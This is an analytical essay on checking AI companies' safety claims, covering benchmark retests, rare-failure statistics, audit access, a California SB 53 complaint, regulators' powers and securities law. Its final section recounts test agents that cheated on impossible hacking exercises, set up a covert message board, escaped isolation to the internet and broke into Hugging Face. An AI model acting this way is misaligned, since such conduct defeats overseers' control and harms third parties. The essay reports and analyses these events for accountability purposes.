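A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should be harder to disprove, because the public version's safeguards can hide the ability. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can try to remove the safeguards and then test for the ability. Otherwise, they need special access from the developer.

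Claims that a behaviour is rare are hard to test because they require many trials. If a tester sees no violations in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 trials would therefore take about 30,000 clean trials. Those trials would also have to resemble the model's ordinary work, which may take place inside the company, and the results could look too good if the model detects that it is being tested.

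Readers will probably catch some contradictions in published documents, as they can in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1. But system cards consist largely of summaries and verdicts, and contain much less raw data than a physics paper. A company can reduce the risk of contradicting itself by publishing less, and omitted tests will probably be especially hard to detect.

A false claim about containment may leave no evidence outside the company until a model escapes. If the model then enters someone else's computers, the victim may have logs that the developer does not control. Judging by what the three exposures needed, such claims will often go unchallenged until an accident happens.

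Claims about internal models and about whether a company followed its own safety framework will probably be the hardest to check. Outsiders have no product to test, so exposure depends on employees, surviving records and an authority that can demand those records. Outside evaluators may help, but if they need the company's permission to keep working, they have little incentive to report problems, like auditors who fear losing a client. Proving that a company knew its claim was false will probably be even harder, because it usually takes private messages or testimony from the people involved.

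## o3 and Llama 4, 2025: outsiders retested the released models

In April 2025, outsiders tested two new AI models, OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and got much worse results than the companies had advertised. Each company had published a score for one version of its model and then released another. Outsiders found the discrepancy within days of release because they could repeat the same tests on the released models. Most safety claims are harder to check this way because they often concern abilities that the public version hides, models that the company never releases, or failures too rare to appear in a small test.

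### o3 and the FrontierMath score

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

The public could not use o3 until April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result for the released model, about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Luck doesn't explain the gap, because chance usually moves scores on a test of a few hundred problems by only two or three percentage points.

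Wenda Zhou of OpenAI explained that the company had changed the model to make it cheaper, faster and more useful in practice, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. A second testing organisation, the nonprofit ARC Prize, saw a similar drop on its own abstract puzzles. In December the preview version had scored 76%, or 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power. In April the released o3 scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and did not offer the preview's level of computing, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports. On the high setting, the released model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles but got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left the 82% off its leaderboard because models tend to finish the easier puzzles first.

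Epoch's retest showed that people using o3 would not get the advertised performance under Epoch's settings, but it did not show that OpenAI had invented the 25.2%. OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower score for o3, of 10% or less, which fits what Epoch found. The two tests also used different versions of FrontierMath, with different numbers of problems. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the software around a model can also affect its score, by up to 11% for GPT-5 on a programming test.

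The problems also contained many mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems in the full set (42%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Neither score therefore accurately measured how much of this mathematics o3 could do. The mistakes probably do not explain the gap between the scores, since flawed problems affected both tests.

Some critics had a more serious suspicion, that OpenAI had trained the earlier version of o3 on FrontierMath's answers. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned 300 of its problems and could see the solutions to most of them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and did so only around the time of the o3 announcement. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". A lower score for the released model could not show whether the suspicion was true. A better check would have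 compared the earlier version's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Epoch was preparing 50 of the latter.

The funding also limited who could do the retest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, but could test any model on them and publish the result. The retest, which contradicted OpenAI's claim, therefore depended on a term in Epoch's contract with OpenAI.

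### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

On LMArena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on April 5, claimed that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost and cited an LMArena rating of 1417. The same sentence attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which Meta had not released.

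Many users noticed that the Maverick on LMArena behaved very differently from the one available elsewhere, according to Interconnects' *Llama 4*. On April 8, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge for themselves. They showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the released model, and by April 11 users were pointing out that it had come 32nd (TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

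Meta told TechCrunch that it experimented with many variants and that this one, which it had optimised for chat, also performed well on LMArena.

This retest isolated the cause better than Epoch's did, because the site, the method and the month were the same and the model was the main thing that had changed. LMArena had also kept the first version's answers and could show how they differed. None of this established what Meta had intended, and the announcement did contain the word "experimental". The evidence on intent came from an insider, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

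The released Maverick's 32nd place on LMArena did not prove that it was a poor model. Voters there may simply have preferred a chattier style. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many tests. It has since fallen to 160th of 248.

The site, now called Arena, has tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if the company does not. Companies may still test several unreleased variants in private. If a company tests ten equally good variants and releases the one with the highest score, that score will probably be partly due to luck. Arena reduces this problem by treating the score as preliminary until enough people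 have voted on the released model.

### Why outsiders caught both so quickly

Each company had advertised a score on a test that an outside organisation maintained, and that organisation could run the test itself as soon as the model was released. Both models were also famous enough that many people were looking closely at them.

Even so, the o3 claim stood for almost four months, because OpenAI had not released the model. Epoch AI runs its own tests only on models it can access, which excludes any that a company uses only internally. It could not have retested o3 if OpenAI had never released it.

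Exact numbers help because people can compare them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its announcement gave a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a score of 87.8% on one test. Three hours later the figure was 78%, and the next day it was 83%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Fortune had saved copies of the page, so it could show each change. Saved copies of a safety report would also reveal a change in the company's verdict from "very low" risk to "low", but a verdict that vague may stay the same when the evidence changes slightly.

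Testing one version and releasing another can mislead people about safety as well as ability. The experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 for weapons risk mostly used an earlier version. Outsiders cannot repeat that assessment as Epoch repeated the mathematics test, because the public does not have the version without safeguards.

### What the public version hides

When a released model refuses to help design a weapon, the refusal does not show whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards are working.

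Users may not know that a safeguard has affected their results. Simula found that Anthropic had added a background measure to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The released o3's low score contradicted the company's claim, but a released model's low score on a test for a dangerous ability would seem to confirm a company's claim that the model lacks that ability, even if the claim were false.

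Internal models are even harder to check because outsiders cannot test them at all. Testing a similar public model is a poor substitute, since even two versions of o3 performed very differently. Outsiders can also lose access to a public model. When Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users to comply with a US export-control order, so outsiders had only the documents.

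### How many tests a rare failure takes

The rule that n clean trials still leave room for a failure rate of about 3/n comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

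After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. After 3,000, it could be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times a day. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a tester running 3,000 trials would have a 3% chance of seeing any failures.

Finding a failure does not necessarily refute the company's claim either. Suppose the company claims a failure rate below one in 10,000, and a tester finds one failure in 3,000 trials. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, about 26% of tests that size would find at least one failure, so the result could easily be bad luck. Fewer than 4% would find two or more, so a second failure would be real evidence against the claim.

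These calculations overstate how much the tests show, because real trials are seldom independent. If someone repeats 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the 3,000 trials may provide little more information than 30 independent ones. The upper bound would then be about 10%, not 0.1%. Outsiders also usually cannot see the company's logs of ordinary use, which would help them choose realistic scenarios.

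The formula also doesn't suit claims about jailbreaks, because an attacker searches for a request that works and then reuses it, rather than sending requests at random. For those claims, the testers' skill and persistence matter more than the number of requests.

### When deeper access helps

Access to a model's internal workings would help with some of these problems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much it helps by training small detector programs for three auditing tasks. They varied the detectors' size, their access to the model's internals and the number of queries they could use.

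In the first task, the detectors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. Seeing inside the model hardly helped, because the outputs already contained the answer. More queries and larger detectors helped more, so an outsider with an ordinary account may be able to check this kind of claim well, given enough money and time.

The second task was to tell whether a developer had secretly replaced the model's answer to one question with its answer to another. With only the final answers, the detectors did no better than guessing, however many queries they used. They improved once they could see numbers from inside the model. Theranos exploited a similar weakness when it ran customers' samples on other makers' machines, because a test result did not show which machine had produced it.

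In the third task, detectors had to recognise lies by four language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors with 3,000 examples but no access to the models' internal layers averaged 0.90. Those with 100 examples and access to one layer did slightly better, at 0.92, and those with 3,000 examples and one layer reached 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

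However, even with full access and the most data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, extra access made them worse. Auditors therefore can't rely on internal access to reveal a new form of deception.

The study supports giving auditors access suited to the claim they are checking, but its exact figures may not hold for the strongest models. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the largest language model in the third had 72 billion parameters. Improved detectors might also perform better with the same access. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether company logs or internal documents help, and an auditor would need those to check whether a company followed its own safety framework.

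### How many published claims outsiders can check

Two audits from 2026 examined the documents instead of the models. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether outsiders could verify AI companies' claims using only the information released with them. It scored 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers on a six-part rubric. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to what a tester would need.

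This trial of the method was small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of the industry's claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. A claim can also fail the rubric and still be true. OpenAI's FrontierMath score would probably have failed in December 2024 even if it was correct, because outsiders had neither the model nor the problems.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims on a three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The sample consisted of 68 model cards from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Many of these documents were not system cards for leading models. The result suggests that safety claims are harder to support than other claims, but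 the percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

Meta's Llama 4 announcement contains a safety claim that is hard to verify. Meta wrote that the new models refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model, and that fewer than 1% of refusals were unequal. Anyone could download Maverick and question it, but the announcement does not list the questions Meta used. An outsider who wrote a new set and got a different result could not tell whether Meta was wrong or the new questions were harder.

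### The risk of breaking the rules

Asking o3 to solve mathematics problems or Maverick to chat is ordinary use, but testing a safeguard means trying to get past it, which AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid. A tester who succeeds may lose the account needed to confirm the finding and may fear a lawsuit.

In a 2024 paper, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for such work. Companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, or suspend their accounts. Goyal and colleagues list the paper among studies of the obstacles to auditing.

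A request from an honest tester can look exactly like one from an attacker, and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Companies could ask testers to register first, but a company that chooses its own testers may favour friendly ones, and it would know who was testing it. The researchers who compared Theranos with its competitors avoided that second problem by sending ordinary customers and telling the company only afterwards. As a compromise, an independent body could approve testers and keep their names from the company unless the company moved to suspend one of them.

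Such protection would most help outsiders check claims about safeguards on released models, because they already have the access they need. It would not let anyone test an internal model or a version without safeguards.

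## GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026: a complaint under California's disclosure law

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own Preparedness Framework required for such a model. If so, the company may have broken SB 53, a California law that had taken effect in January. The group compared two documents OpenAI had published, so it did not need access to the model. Those documents support the group's reading of the framework better than OpenAI's, but they leave out facts a court would need.

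### The framework and the system card

The disputed safeguards protect against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its rules in a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside OpenAI, and gives no further condition.

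OpenAI relies on a condition in the risk column, where it warns that a model skilled at hacking could get around its sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a person directing them.

In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any High cybersecurity model used internally needed the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

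OpenAI's reading has some support. Under the framework, staff are meant to work out how a risk could arise and then choose safeguards to match, and the risk that calls for misalignment safeguards involves autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from before the dispute, summarised the rule much as Midas did but added the word "probably".

However, the safeguards column states other conditions explicitly. It requires protection against misuse "for external deployment" and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use. If OpenAI also meant autonomy to be a condition, it should have said so there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

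An appendix to the framework lists five claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. Autonomy therefore matters on either reading, and the two sides disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Midas reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy, or put other protections in place, before using it widely, while OpenAI reads it as requiring neither unless the model had shown autonomy.

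OpenAI would have struggled to meet the stricter standard. The appendix suggests supporting the claim with tests of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust ones. It used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line computing tasks. It had also monitored its staff's use of similar models for five months, but not in real time. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it justifies its protections.

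### How autonomous the model was

OpenAI's tests gave mixed evidence. In simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 hacking scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body with early access, saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Midas also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks of autonomous work.

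The score of 12 out of 15 is less impressive than it looks, because a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The simulated networks were also easier targets than well-defended real ones. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, the model completed none of the multi-stage attacks.

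These results are compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, but the company used two standards of proof to reach it. It treated the model as High partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, yet it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of that ability. The framework defines the two abilities in nearly the same way, so a company that cannot rule out the first can hardly be confident that the model lacks the second.

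Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging machine-learning work than earlier models, though it rarely acted deceptively. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model is unable to do.

In July, newer OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and reportedly operated on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking, "so where are the safeguards now". The break-in shows how quickly the exception OpenAI relied on could stop applying, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy in February. OpenAI later announced that it monitors every use of GPT-6 Astra as an agent, including in training, and that the monitors can trigger a security response to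 interrupt the model.

The published documents don't show whether OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex on a large scale internally. The company said its monitoring covered nearly all its internal Codex use, but did not say how many employees used this model. The documents also don't show what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews such decisions, concluded before the release. The spokesperson said the group's judgement supported the finding on autonomy. The framework commits OpenAI to recording the group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record, but outsiders cannot read it.

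### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can serve as this report. Developers may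 remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but large developers must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A false statement is material, roughly, if it is important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgement. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence.

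This exception covers statements, but not a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI could argue that it honestly and reasonably believed it had complied, and that it had disclosed its interpretation in the system card. That might defeat an accusation of misleading the public, but it would not excuse a breach if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced the cap from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits. Another change kept risk assessments of internally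 used models out of public view. Developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

Midas's legal argument also assumes that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework. On May 28, almost four months after the dispute began, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. It is unclear which document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February.

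The new framework leaves out the disputed rule. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of its risk levels for losing control of a model as exploratory. It would be much harder to identify a breach by repeating Midas's comparison with this document. OpenAI still maintains the Preparedness Framework, but now presents it as covering practices that can go beyond the law. SB 53 allows this kind of change if the company publishes any material change to its legal framework, and the reason for it, within 30 days. Johnston had complained in February that the law requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

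### The attorney general's response

In February the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its later announcements concerned other events. In August Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and said his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company over cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

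None of these announcements settled whether OpenAI should have had misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The delay does not mean the complaint was weak. Bonta had limited staff for such work and announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" only in late 2025. A break-in at another company also gives a prosecutor a victim and a clear harm, whereas the February complaint was about a precaution that may have been missing.

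### Google's missing model card

A year earlier, critics could do little more than complain when a company failed to publish a safety report. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that a card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still none a week later. Google published one later in April.

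Google had promised more than this at the White House in July 2023, when it pledged to publish reports on major new models, covering tests for dangerous capabilities and the models' important limitations. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All these promises were voluntary, so no regulator could fine Google for publishing a report late. Google also did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

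The same omission would now be among the easiest violations of SB 53 to prove, because the law requires the report no later than the model's release and anyone can compare the two dates. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is harder to prove because OpenAI published a detailed report, so the argument is about what its words mean.

### When the documents agree

Midas could complain within days and at almost no cost because OpenAI had written a fairly specific rule and then been fairly open about what it had done. Midas would have had much less to quote if OpenAI had put the autonomy condition in the safeguards column, or had left the weakness of its monitoring out of the system card.

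Comparing documents can catch a company that is careless or changes its mind, but not one that repeats the same false claim. If OpenAI's staff had found strong evidence of autonomy and the company had reported finding none, readers would have seen no contradiction between the framework and the system card. Theranos's claims to investors were also consistent, and it took employees and internal records to expose them.

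SB 53 requires every framework and report to cover certain subjects, which limits how far a company can avoid contradictions by publishing less. But companies still have a lot of freedom over how specific to be. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether rules centred on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risks. If a company's documents are consistent but false, a regulator needs to see the evidence behind them to catch the falsehood.

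### What regulators can demand

SB 53 does not let California enter a company's offices or test its models. The attorney general can use general investigative powers to demand records, as Bonta did with the September subpoena, but he has to know what to ask for, and a company can delay or resist. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

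New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that the New York law sets a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers must report them within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Pao and colleagues describe no power to inspect a company or test its models.

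The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable models to have a policy like the Preparedness Framework. The European Commission can demand documents and other information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and to its source code. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

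Under the original Act, the Commission could start using these powers on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules cover uses such as recruitment and are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

The Commission can therefore demand records and run tests, which are two of the three inspection powers that exposed Theranos's laboratory. It lacks the third, the American laboratory inspectors' right to enter unannounced. Its powers also apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in California. That would be a serious gap in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the disputed safeguards concerned use inside the company.

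The US Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to describe their business practices, even if it has not accused them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask makers of companion chatbots what they had told users and parents about their products' features and harms. In contrast, CAISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI gave it access.

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, which Bonta opposed. The Senate rejected the ban in July, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them.

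In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed another approach, which was to base a national framework on the state laws and strengthen CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" and that the proposal appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. A single national rule would be simpler for companies to follow, but copying SB 53 into federal law would not add a power of inspection, because SB 53 does not contain one.

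### Safety claims and securities law

Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, securities law has given its investors another way to challenge misleading safety claims. That law also applies to private companies that sell shares, as the Theranos prosecutions showed, but a public company has many more shareholders who can sue, and its share price reacts to news.

Investors suing under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material to investors, and that it did so knowingly or recklessly, a state of mind lawyers call scienter. They must also prove that they relied on the statement when they traded and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss. If the statement appears in the documents that register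 a share offering, investors who bought those shares generally do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

A lawsuit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise, shows how courts may treat technical claims. Executives had said the cars were "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected the challenge to "fully driverless" because investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The judge let the challenge to "Level 4" continue because an industry standard defines the term, so the court could compare the cars with that definition.

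By the same logic, "our models are safe" would probably be too vague to support a lawsuit, while a statement that a model falls below a defined threshold might support one. But Anthropic itself defined CB-2, its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and deciding whether a model falls below it takes considerable judgement. Courts usually treat such judgements as opinions. To show that an opinion is misleading, investors generally have to prove that the company did not believe it, that it contained a false fact, or that the company left out important facts about its basis. Anthropic disclosed that the experts used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1. Leaving that out might have made its opinion misleading.

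The Cruise case also depended on comparing records. After one of its cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The full account came out only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit. The judge compared Cruise's statements with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough for investors to argue that the company had knowingly misled them. Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be compared with AI companies' statements in the same way.

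Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a precise definition. This would also make a safety claim harder to test. They also advise companies to document the basis for every claim about AI before making it, which would help anyone who later investigated a safety claim.

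Investors also have difficulty proving what a company knew. A court can order the company to hand over internal emails and test results, but in these cases it normally does so only after refusing to dismiss the lawsuit. To avoid dismissal, investors must already have specific facts that strongly suggest the company acted knowingly or recklessly. They can sometimes get those facts from a regulator's file or a contradiction between published documents, but otherwise they usually need someone who worked at the company to provide them.

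## The Hugging Face attack, 2026: assurances about testing come under legal challenge

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging it had misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored such tests. No outsider could have checked those assurances beforehand. The public found out because the agents attacked another company, which noticed the intrusion and announced it.

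An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. These agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

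Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code and data.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company had detected and contained an intrusion earlier that week. Staff could tell that AI agents were responsible but did not know whose model the agents ran on. They reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. They first tried to use commercial AI models, but safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so they had to use an openly downloadable model instead.

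OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and it warned Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

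OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. After describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had detected a different intrusion, though a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. California's complaint makes the opposite error by stating that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published timeline puts its own discovery first. OpenAI found out on its own that agents were loose in its network, but it needed Hugging Face's help to learn what they had done outside it.

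### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, agents in training began leaving one another messages on May 12, using an internal service meant to supply them with software. On May 26 they used the same service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the known route and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents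 were on the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Other responders had identified it eight days earlier, so the people deciding whether to restart the tests apparently lacked information that their colleagues had. This suggests poor communication more than deliberate deception, but it also means a senior person at OpenAI could have given a sincere but badly mistaken assurance about the tests in early July.

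The July 21 announcement mentioned none of these warnings. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI described the May message boards at a security conference in August and published the fuller timeline later that month.

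### What OpenAI had said about its tests

In the July announcement, OpenAI wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment", with network access limited to installing software through an internal service. The escape happened through that service. OpenAI was open about the isolation having failed, but its phrase made the escape look like a rare defeat of a strong system, when agents had already got through the same service in May. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier the company had also described pausing another unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

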